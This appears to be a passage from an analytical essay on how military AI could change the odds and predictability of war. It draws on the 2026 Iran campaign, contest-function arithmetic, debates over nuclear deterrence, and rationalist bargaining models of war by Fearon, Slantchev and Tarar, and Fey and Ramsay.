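Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. Both accounts could be right, since a campaign can destroy its intended targets without ending the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

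The war is fairly strong evidence against assuming that faster targeting leads to victory, because the United States had both speed and an enormous advantage in firepower. It is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, since nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without it. Iran also lacked comparable systems, so we can learn little from the war about how two armies with advanced AI would fare against each other.

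### How decisiveness magnifies an error

Economists who study conflict use contest functions to relate strength to the chance of victory. A common one is

p = R^m / (R^m + 1)

- p is a state's chance of winning.
- R is its relative force effectiveness. If R is 1.2, its forces are 20 per cent more effective than the enemy's.
- m is decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in effectiveness raises the chance of victory.

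When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, however effective its forces are. When m is 1, a state with forces twice as effective as its rival's wins two wars in three. When m is 10, it wins about 999 in 1,000.

Now suppose analysts think that two sides are equal, but could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning if R = 1/1.2 | Chance of winning if R = 1.2 |
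|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

If m is 1, the analysts' error hardly matters, because the war is close to a coin toss anyway. If m is 10, the same error separates a probable defeat from a probable victory. The reason is easier to see in another form of the equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = m × ln R

Decisiveness, m, multiplies the logarithm of R, so it also multiplies any error in that logarithm. When the two sides are nearly equal, a 1 per cent error in R changes the chance of winning by about m/4 percentage points, which is 0.25 points when m is 1 and 2.5 points when m is 10.

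High decisiveness causes this problem only when the sides are close in strength. If analysts estimate R at 2.4 and could again be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the stronger state's chance of winning is above 0.999 across the whole range when m is 10, and between 0.67 and 0.74 when m is 1. Automated combat could therefore make wars easier to predict when one side is much stronger, but much harder to predict when the sides are close. If China's lag of four to eight months makes only a modest difference in fighting power, the two countries may be in the range where errors in estimating R matter most.

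Analysts would also have to know m. If they knew that R was exactly 1.2 but knew only that m was between 1 and 10, the chance of winning could be anything from 0.55 to 0.86.

The formula simplifies war by considering only the ratio of the two forces, so it gives ten ships against five the same odds as 1,000 against 500. Some economists prefer a function based on the difference between the forces, which would make the larger battle far more one-sided. Economists have not agreed on which function fits war better. Both also treat victory as a single event, which does not describe the war in Iran.

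### Would automated wars be decisive?

Speed is a reason to expect a high value of m. Suppose that a war consists of many separate engagements, that one side has a 52 per cent chance of winning each, and that whoever wins the majority wins the war. That side's chance of winning the war is about 66 per cent with 101 engagements and about 90 per cent with 1,001. In the contest function, the 90 per cent result corresponds to an m of about 27. Human forces might take months to fight 1,001 engagements, which would give the losing side time to change its methods, but machines might fight them all in a day.

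Software is also easy to copy. An air force has to teach a better way of flying to each pilot, but it can send a better program to every drone in its fleet overnight. A small improvement made in one laboratory could then shift the odds in all of the fleet's engagements at once.

If every drone runs the same program, an enemy that finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. Fearon thinks that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least for a while, if it alone could find such flaws and disable its adversary's command systems.

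A fault can do wide damage even if no enemy finds it. Suppose 1,000 human analysts each have a 5 per cent chance, independently, of choosing a wrong target on a given day. They will make about 50 mistakes, and almost never fewer than 30 or more than 70. If 1,000 copies of one program share a flaw that has a 5 per cent chance of making them all choose wrongly that day, the average is still 50 mistakes, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Maven had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025, so many people could be relying on the same faulty output.

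On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A targeting system may have passed on an error that led to the strike. O'Connor writes that press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But the Pentagon has not published its findings, and GZERO Media warned in March that people were blaming AI for failures even without evidence that anyone had used it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often caused such deaths before AI, and that AI can speed up such errors when it merely copies existing tasks.

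Shared faults tend to make the result one-sided but can also make it harder to predict. If all 1,001 engagements depend on the same hidden flaw, they amount to a single engagement, and the better side's chance of winning falls from 90 per cent back to 52.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) makes the most sweeping case that AI will be decisive in war, predicting that AI exceeding human ability will arrive within a decade and disrupt war immediately and totally. No army has yet used such systems. Weisiger accepts that AGI fighting at superhuman speed might overwhelm local defences with drone swarms, but expects its advantages to be limited.

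A sensible enemy can limit an AI's advantage by being unpredictable. Even a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors can win only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Fearon applies the same idea to a general who picks the direction of attack by tossing coins in private, since no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Germany conquered France in 1940, but Weisiger notes that the advancing army could have been cut off and encircled if the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed.

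Defenders can also reduce the effect of an advantage by dispersing, taking cover and giving up ground to gain time. Attackers have to cross open ground, so Fearon expects better surveillance and firepower to help defenders on balance. Weisiger adds that military AGI would probably have blind spots at first, just as current models fail at some simple tasks, and that the enemy would look for them.

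In a long war both sides have time to adapt, so a small initial lead may matter little by the end. Lindsay takes the drone war in Ukraine as evidence that automation can make a war of attrition worse instead of ending it.

Nobody knows the value of m for a war between automated forces, because nobody has fought one. The wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine suggest that m may depend on how much time the losing side has to adapt. If machines could settle a war before either side found a countermeasure, the war in Ukraine would be a poor guide.

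### Why peacetime tests settle so little

A government could try to reduce the uncertainty by testing its systems before a war. Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted an automated shield against Soviet missiles. David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the shield's software because he believed nobody could make it trustworthy. Lindsay's 2023 article revisits his reasons.

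The programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. They could not test the system under realistic conditions, and it would have to work the first time. Parnas observed that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to warships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

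Modern AI learns from examples and is less brittle than the software Parnas knew, but an enemy can still change how it behaves. A simulator can pit two drone programs against each other thousands of times. It takes about 2,400 duels to tell a program that wins 52 per cent of them from one that wins half, and running that many would take little computing power. But the tester has to guess how the real enemy will behave. American forces could practise against the best open-weight Chinese model, for example, and then meet a version that its owners had retrained the week before.

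A software update can also make a test result out of date overnight. After an update, a fleet of drones may fight quite differently even though it looks the same from outside. An estimate of its autopilot may therefore describe a program that its owner has already replaced, whereas an estimate of a tank's armour stays useful for years.

More realistic tests also reveal more, and a rival that watches them can prepare a countermeasure. But if a navy secretly tests a new way to jam drones, only its own government learns how well it works, so the two governments' estimates may move further apart.

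Cyber intrusions make even a government's tests of its own forces hard to interpret. Fearon notes that when something fails in an exercise, the government may not know whether the cause was its own mistake or an intruder. An intruder might also leave the systems alone until war begins. He thinks this uncertainty could slightly favour peace if it affects both sides, because each would have less confidence in any complex operation.

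### AI advice on the odds of victory

Governments might use AI to estimate their chances of winning a war. People have long overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses it would involve. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) concedes that a machine would not want revenge or give in to groupthink, and could process far more information than a human staff. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that includes Fearon's paper, also suggests that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

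Renic nevertheless doubts that AI can estimate the chance of success, because success has no fixed meaning. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering what Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A system that learns from past wars has to label such different results as success. It is also likely to give more weight to things it can count, such as tanks and money, than to morale, will and luck. American officials in Vietnam had many statistics, including counts of enemy dead, but underestimated North Vietnam's determination to keep fighting.

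Forecasters improve by checking their forecasts against events, but wars between great powers are too rare for them to do this. Suppose an AI tool gives its government an 80 per cent chance of winning each of ten wars, when the true chance is only 60 per cent. The government would still have about a one in six chance of winning at least eight and concluding that the tool was right. Even ten wars might therefore not expose the error, and no modern state will fight that many comparable wars. Fearon argues more generally that models and simulations may improve, but that it will be very difficult to tell whether their forecasts are better or highly misleading.

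An AI tool could also hide uncertainty that a human adviser would admit. When R is 1.2, the chance of victory is 55 per cent if m is 1 and 86 per cent if m is 10. A tool that gives these two values of m equal weight will report the average, 70 per cent, even though there is no evidence about which value is closer to the truth. A leader who sees only this seemingly precise average might never ask about m.

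Leaders may also trust such a tool more than they should. Horowitz describes experiments in which people monitored a system, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when reliable information contradicted it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have also found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it, and many heads of government may well be in that group.

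AI will probably help most with narrow questions that have checkable answers, such as how many days a rival's fuel would last. Better answers would improve the estimate of R much more than the estimate of m, and they could not supply information the rival has kept secret. Even if two governments both used excellent tools, each would still enter detailed data about its own forces and guesses about the other's.

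### Could an AI lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The contest function assumes that the winner of the fighting wins the war. Between nuclear powers this may be false, because a state that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy its enemy's cities. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger and more skilful side tends to win. A grave crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may win if it cares more. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

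The auction depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If AI let one state destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once and intercept the rest, the rival could not retaliate and so would have nothing to bid.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such a strike could become feasible by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to do six things at once:

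1. Stop the rival from launching its missiles as soon as it detects the attack.
2. Find and destroy its submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its missile silos.
5. Shoot down any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks all of these are physically possible and that cost has been the obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defending side goes bankrupt first. AI could reverse this by doing most of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

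A state with a large AI lead could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would locate mobile launchers and look for the surface wakes that moving submarines leave in some conditions. Laser satellites would search the top 200 metres of the sea in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The state would also keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

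Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving than the predicted tenfold fall in costs. In the accounts of two American launch companies, 28 to 48 per cent of spending goes to research and development, 21 to 22 per cent to administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent to production. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects savings in production too, because components and manufacturing involve a lot of engineering, but does not estimate their total.

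Even a tenfold saving might not be enough. In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring it down to the price of the missile.

Fearon, writing nine months before Pimpale, argued that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. A threatened state could use many cheap decoys and isolate its command systems from outside networks so that no AI could reach them through the internet. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Lake Qinghai,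 where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

Fearon's other main argument is that nobody could test a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, against an enemy doing everything it could to prevent them. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons, the strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the survivors. If the failures are independent, there is still about one chance in four that at least one weapon gets through. The attacker could not be sure of the 99 per cent figure either, because it would have no real strikes to measure it from.

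Horowitz doubts that the attacker could track its targets well enough. Even if a satellite finds a mobile launcher, the attacker still has to send the launcher's position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. Pimpale mentions submarine-launched missiles that can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour would be 10 kilometres away by then, so the attacker would need to redirect the missile in flight. Tracking submarines would also be hard, because underwater drones are small, short of power and barely able to communicate. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but following even these would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

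Pimpale and Fearon disagree less about what AI can design than about how the threatened state would respond.

| Issue | What Pimpale has to assume | What Fearon has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | AI makes the attacker's hardware about ten times cheaper, while the rival's costs stay the same | The rival can afford decoys, more launchers or other means of delivery |
| Time | The attacker completes its satellites, drones and interceptors before the rival can adapt | The rival notices these projects and responds in time |
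| Detection | The attacker can track nearly every submarine and launcher continuously | Some weapons will always remain hidden |
| Confidence | A leader would risk cities on a system that nobody has tested in war | Leaders recognise how uncertain the odds are and are unwilling to gamble |

On present evidence, Fearon's assumptions are easier to accept, at least for a country with a large and varied arsenal. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would take years to launch and would be hard to hide, and Pimpale's discussion of the threatened state's options leaves out decoys and smuggled weapons. The case is weaker for a small arsenal. Britain and France have no mobile launchers, so an attacker that learned to track submarines would be much closer to being able to disarm them.

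Leaders might act on the fear of a disarming strike long before one was possible. Horowitz argues that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more willing it will be to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces, and says North Korea and Pakistan might be tempted. This argument depends on secure governments staying cautious, which Horowitz thinks likely because armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. Pimpale also expects worried states to rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack.

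Such warnings can be false. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a malfunction. A state that automated the decision to save a few minutes would lose that check.

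## How disagreement over the chance of winning can cause war

Two governments can disagree about who would win a war and still avoid fighting one. War costs lives and money whoever wins, so both could do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the division that fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. An explanation has to show why the two sides could not find a settlement they both preferred to war, not only that each hoped to gain by fighting.

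The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon examined this idea with a simple bargaining model, and political scientists have since used versions of the model to debate whether Blainey was right.

### The settlements that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it.

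- p is A's chance of winning.
- cA and cB are the costs of war to A and to B, measured as shares of the prize.

On average A gets p − cA from a war, so it will accept any share at least that large. B gets 1 − p − cB, so it will let A have anything up to p + cB. The bargaining range is the set of divisions between these two limits. Its width is cA + cB, so as long as war is costly, both sides prefer some divisions to fighting.

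In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Because the model measures costs relative to the value of the prize, the same losses count for less when a state values the prize more. Lindsay suggests that TSMC's chip factories might make Taiwan more important to the United States. If so, the relative cost to the United States of a war over the island would fall even if the same number of people died, unless the war destroyed the factories.

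The model also assumes that the states can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can in principle, since one side can pay the other or make concessions on a different issue. Domestic politics may still rule out a division. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody proposed dividing the reign between the candidates. Leaders who regarded Taiwan's status as equally indivisible might find no workable compromise even if they agreed about the odds of winning.

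### When the estimates leave no settlement

Leaders have to act on estimates of p. Let pA be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and pB be B's estimate of A's chance. A will accept no less than pA − cA, and B will give no more than pB + cB. A settlement therefore exists only if

pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.70, B puts A's chance at 0.45, and war would do each of them damage worth 0.10 of what they are disputing. A will accept no less than 0.60 of it, but B will give up no more than 0.55. The estimates differ by 0.25 and the damage adds up to only 0.20, so no division satisfies both sides.

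This is a case of mutual optimism, because A gives itself a 0.70 chance and B gives itself 0.55, which add up to more than 1. But mutual optimism does not always prevent a settlement. If B put A's chance at 0.55 and its own at 0.45, the total would still exceed 1, at 1.15, but B would now concede up to 0.65. Any share for A between 0.60 and 0.65 would satisfy both.

Fearon considers three reasons why governments might disagree about the odds:

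1. Leaders may be emotional, and believe, for example, that their own soldiers are braver than the enemy's.
2. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions.
3. One government may know something about its strength that the other does not.

Blainey relied mainly on the first, and wrote of "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon accepts that the first two happen, but argues that only the third could make perfectly rational governments disagree, because rational people with the same information should reach the same probability.

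Private information can fully explain a war only if something also stops the governments from sharing it. A rational government would realise that its own estimate leaves out whatever its rival knows. If the two governments shared their secrets, they could agree on the odds and find a settlement.

### A gamble on the rival's weakness

In a stricter version of the model, a rational government could knowingly risk a war. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) uses this version to defend Blainey's idea. State B makes a single offer to state A, which is dissatisfied with what it has. A can accept or fight. A knows whether it is strong or weak, but B knows only the probability of each.

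- pS is A's chance of winning if it is strong.
- pW is A's chance of winning if it is weak.
- q is the probability that A is strong, as B sees it.

B has two offers worth considering. The generous offer is pS − cA, which A accepts whether it is strong or weak, leaving B with 1 − pS + cA. The low offer is pW − cA. If A is weak, it accepts and B keeps 1 − pW + cA. If A is strong, it fights and B gets 1 − pS − cB on average.

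If A is weak, B gains pS − pW by making the low offer instead of the generous one. If A is strong, B loses cA + cB, because it has brought on a war that the generous offer would have prevented. The low offer is therefore better for B when

(1 − q)(pS − pW) > q(cA + cB)

Rearranging this gives a threshold for q:

q < (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB)

Suppose a strong A would win with probability 0.7 and a weak A with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.10 by fighting. The generous offer is 0.60 and the low one is 0.30. Compared with the generous offer, the low offer leaves B 0.30 better off if A is weak and 0.20 worse off if A is strong. B therefore does better with the low offer when the chance that A is strong is below 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. B will make the low offer even if it thinks there is a 59 per cent chance that A is strong and will fight.

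War can happen here even if B isn't wrong about anything. Suppose q is 0.5. B's estimate of A's chance of winning is then the average of 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.55. A strong A puts its own chance at 0.70. The difference of 0.15 is less than the total cost of war, so by the earlier test there are settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. B could avoid war by offering 0.60. It offers 0.30 instead because there is a 50% chance that A is weak and will accept. If A is strong, it rejects the offer and goes to war.

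The threshold rises when the difference between a strong A and a weak one is larger, because the low offer then lets B keep more if A turns out to be weak. It falls when war would do more damage.

| Difference in A's chance of winning, pS − pW | Threshold with costs of 0.05 each | Costs of 0.10 each | Costs of 0.20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
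| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Uncertainty about a rival's AI would widen this difference most if automated wars were decisive. In the earlier illustration, the same error in assessing two equal forces left the chance of winning uncertain by about 0.1 when decisiveness was 1 and by about 0.4 when it was 5. With costs of 0.10 each, the threshold rises from about a third in the first case to about two-thirds in the second, so B will gamble on much worse odds.

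The dissatisfied state can also be the one that gambles. In Fearon's version, a state seizes as much as it thinks its rival will tolerate, without knowing how strong the rival is or how much it dreads war. For example, Beijing might judge American strength from public AI models, then decide how hard to press over Taiwan. If unreleased models had made American forces stronger than Beijing thought, Washington might fight over a demand that Beijing expected it to accept.

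### Cheaper wars and more destructive wars

Automation could reduce losses in war by taking soldiers out of danger. Lindsay points out that if the costs of war fall for both sides, the bargaining range shrinks and war becomes more attractive. When war costs each side 0.10, their estimates of the chance of winning can differ by up to 0.20 before a settlement becomes impossible. If those costs fall to 0.05 each, the limit falls to 0.10.

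Lower costs of war also make B more willing to gamble on the low offer. In the main example, halving each side's cost from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75. If B thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that A is strong, it makes the generous offer at the higher cost, and there is no war. At the lower cost it makes the low offer, and the chance of war is 65 per cent.

AI could also raise the costs of war by helping each side destroy more of what the other values. If each side's costs doubled to 0.20, the threshold would fall to 0.43. A and B could also reach a settlement in the first example, because A would accept any share of at least 0.50 and B would give up to 0.65, even though their estimates of A's chances would still differ by 0.25.

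Lindsay thinks it very unlikely that automated wars will be costless. But leaders decide whether to fight based on the costs they expect. If they expect a short war between machines and get a long one that kills many people, those deaths will not have deterred them from fighting.

### Why a strong state cannot just announce its strength

A strong A would gain by telling B that it is strong, since B would then offer 0.60 instead of 0.30. But a weak A would gain just as much by saying the same thing. If B believed such claims, A would make them whether it was strong or weak, so B learns nothing from them. Fearon proves this for a similar game in which the secret is how heavily a state weighs the losses from war. Unless the other state chooses its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change.

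German leaders discounted Russian warnings in this way in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there would certainly be some bluster from St Petersburg. Russia would have given much the same warning if it had been bluffing.

A state can make its claim more believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public promises that would be politically damaging to break. But actions that create a real risk of war are often the most convincing, so a state that tries to correct its rival's mistake in this way may bring about the war it wanted to avoid.

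Automated forces may be poor signals of determination. A government that sends soldiers shows that it will accept casualties. If it sends drones instead, Lindsay argues, the target cannot tell whether the government chose them because they are the most effective weapon or because it is unwilling to lose anyone. The target may then test the government's determination in another way, such as by attacking civilians. Consistent with this, Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

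A government could show evidence of its strength instead of making claims, but the evidence may help its rival prepare, as with the secret AI capabilities discussed earlier. Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon notes that the two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to more than 100 percent, although the Japanese were hardly confident.

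Japan had better information than Russia. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in north-east Asia, and its leaders knew much more than the Russians did about the Japanese army's decade of reform and training. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would have to settle for less. Most historians believe Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

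### Should willingness to fight serve as a warning?

If a rival is also willing to fight, a rational government should ask what the rival knows. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that this question undermines Blainey's explanation, and they illustrate their argument with a dice game.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each of them pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or loses anything. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. A 4 beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two, so she should play if Bob would play with any number. But Bob reasons the same way, so he will play only with a 4, 5 or 6. Against those numbers a 4 can at best tie, so Alice should refuse, and so should Bob if he rolls a 4.

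Now each player will play only with a 5 or a 6. A 5 can at best tie, so they should refuse with a 5 too. That leaves only sixes, which always tie, and the players would still have to pay the fee, so nobody ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. If war begins only when both states stand firm, and either can choose a less costly peaceful settlement instead, private information cannot lead two rational states to fight. The proof assumes that both states start with the same beliefs before they learn their separate secrets, and that both know when they are about to fight. The result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if the states' starting beliefs differ for reasons other than information.

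On this view, a government with an excellent secret model should become less confident when its rival also refuses to back down, because the rival may have a secret model too.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's proof unrealistically assumes each state can impose peace on the other. Suppose a settlement would give B 0.80 of the prize and A only 0.20. In a war, each would have an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 0.25 of the prize to the fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. A would rather fight than take 0.20, but in Fey and Ramsay's model B can choose the settlement and A has to accept it. Neither side has private information here, so the peace cannot result from learning.

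Alice can end the dice game by refusing to play, but a state cannot stop an attack that way. To avoid war, it has to offer its rival something the rival likes at least as much as fighting. Slantchev and Tarar also note that a strong player in a bet wants to look weak so that the other will accept, while a strong state in a crisis wants its rival to recognise its strength and make concessions. But weak states also have reason to pretend to be strong.

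Fey and Ramsay also objected that, in models with a single offer, war happens only because B cannot make another. When A rejects the low offer, B learns that A is strong and would now like to make the generous one. Slantchev and Tarar answer with an example in which A's chance of winning could be 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. War costs each side 0.10, and B gives the middle case a probability of one in three. If B gives the strongest case a probability of 0.3, it starts with the lowest offer. A refusal rules out the weakest case, but B still thinks the middle case is slightly more likely than the strongest. If B could make one more offer, it would make a middling one, and the strongest A would still fight.

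More offers would eventually reveal the truth, but a rival with a reason to attack doesn't have to wait for them. If B could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything, and A would be stuck with a status quo it likes less than fighting. Slantchev and Tarar therefore think a realistic model needs a point when talks end. If one side planned a surprise attack with secret AI, that point could come without much warning.

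The reply seems right about the main assumption, since few states can force peace on a rival that prefers war. But Fey and Ramsay's proof shows that two governments' optimism about winning is not enough to explain a war. Something must also prevent them from learning from each other in time, or from making an acceptable offer once they have.

### One optimist may be enough

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay drop the assumption that both states have to agree to fight. They also dispute what Slantchev and Tarar mean by mutual optimism. In the single-offer model, only A has private information about its strength, and B is "optimistic" only in that it expects A to accept a low offer. Fey and Ramsay say this optimism is one-sided, and that the claimed link between mutual optimism and war no longer holds if B has even a little private information of its own.

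*Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016) compares war to a light in an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch it on. If the light is on and both students are there, it would be a mistake to conclude that it takes two people to switch it on. The paper tries several definitions of mutual optimism and finds that none makes it both necessary and sufficient for war, so mutual optimism is at best a partial explanation.

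This dispute is partly about words, since both pairs of authors accept that in the single-offer model a government with incomplete information may make an offer that leads to war. It still matters in practice because, if Fey and Ramsay are right, correcting one side's overconfidence may not be enough to prevent war, and a crisis can be dangerous even if only one government is optimistic about its chances of winning.

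*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example that fits AI unusually well, because it concerns a new and unproven military technology. Each of two countries has the ability to attack with the technology, a defence against it, or neither. Each knows only its own position, and all three positions are equally likely. The table gives the chance of winning for the country named on the left.

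| | Rival can attack | Rival has a defence | Rival has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Has a defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Peace gives each country half of the prize, and war does each of them damage worth less than about 0.07 of the prize. Averaged across the three possible rivals, a country that can attack has a 57 per cent chance of winning, and so does a country with a defence. Both seem to have reason to fight, because their expected share from war, minus the damage, is more than half.

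But a country's decision to start a war matters only if its rival was not going to start one anyway. In the example's only equilibrium, countries that can attack do so and the others hold back, so the decision matters only against a rival that has a defence or has neither capability. A country that can attack has an average 60 per cent chance of winning against those two types of rival, so it attacks. A country with a defence would win only half the time against them, so it prefers peace. Its overall average was 57 per cent because it included good odds against a rival that can attack, but that rival will start the war anyway.

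Two countries with defences will therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic about their overall chances of winning. If one country can attack and the other can neither attack nor defend, they will fight even though the second is pessimistic. War breaks out in five of the nine possible pairings. If the new technology were an AI system for breaking into military networks, each government might know whether it had such a system or a way to stop one, but not what its rival had.

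In a second example from the same paper, some countries have a hidden vulnerability, and a secure country has a 65 per cent chance of beating a vulnerable one. In all other contests, each side is equally likely to win. Averaged across all possible rivals, a secure country wins only 55 per cent of the time, so if war costs each side 0.10 of the value of the prize, no country expects to do better by fighting than by dividing the prize equally.

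Both peace and war are possible results. If a secure country expects other secure countries to attack, it concludes that any rival holding back must be vulnerable. War against a vulnerable rival is worth 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, more than the 0.50 from peace, so the country attacks, as the other secure countries expected. Pessimism about the average rival therefore does not prevent war when each government treats restraint as a sign of weakness.

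### Optimism between unequal powers

These examples treat victory as a single event and mostly start with states that are fairly evenly matched. But states also go to war when everyone agrees which is stronger. By one widely used index, Russia had about five times the material capabilities of Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) explains how both sides in such a war can rationally see a way to win.

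In Debs's two-round model, the stronger state makes an offer, and the two states fight if the weaker one refuses. The fighting may settle the dispute, and is more likely to when the two sides are very unequal. If it doesn't, the stronger state makes another offer. Each state is unsure how well its rival can fight and how willing its rival is to keep fighting despite the losses (its resolve).

The stronger state may begin with a harsh offer, hoping that the weaker one will collapse in the first battle and need no concessions later. The weaker state may refuse, hoping to survive that battle and get a better offer because the stronger state has tired of the war. Both hopes can be reasonable beforehand, because the first depends mainly on the weaker state's fighting ability and the second on the stronger state's resolve. Debs applies this to the war between the United States and Japan from 1941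 to 1945.

Two governments could agree about which of them leads in AI and still both be optimistic about winning a war. The leader might expect automated strikes to break its rival's forces in the first few days. The rival might accept that it is behind but expect to survive those days and outlast the leader, as Iran survived the opening American strikes in 2026. They could not settle which expectation was right by measuring the gap between their models more accurately, because the outcome depends on the dispersal of forces, stocks of weapons and how much hardship each population will bear.

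### What this means for uncertainty about AI

Much of the uncertainty about military AI is shared, and shared uncertainty need not cause war. In the earlier case, decisiveness could be 1 or 10, and the stronger side's average chance of winning was 0.70. If both governments accept that average and each would lose 0.10 from the fighting itself, they can settle on any share for the stronger side between 0.60 and 0.80.

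Shared uncertainty about who would win may make war less likely, because leaders who dislike gambling will make concessions to avoid a war whose result they can't predict. Fearon notes that weapons that make total victory or total defeat more likely can make war less appealing to both sides, at least if they care most about survival.

The danger of war returns if the two governments resolve the same uncertainty differently. Suppose the stronger side's analysts believe that decisiveness is 10 and the weaker side's believe that it is 1. The stronger side then puts its chance of winning at 0.86, while the weaker side puts the stronger side's chance at 0.55. The stronger side will accept no less than 0.76 and the weaker side will give no more than 0.65, so they cannot settle, even though neither has secret information.

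This disagreement is plausible, although under Fearon's strict definition perfectly rational states with the same evidence would not have it. Fey and Ramsay's proof depends on both sides starting from the same beliefs, and two governments with no automated war to learn from may well start from different ones.

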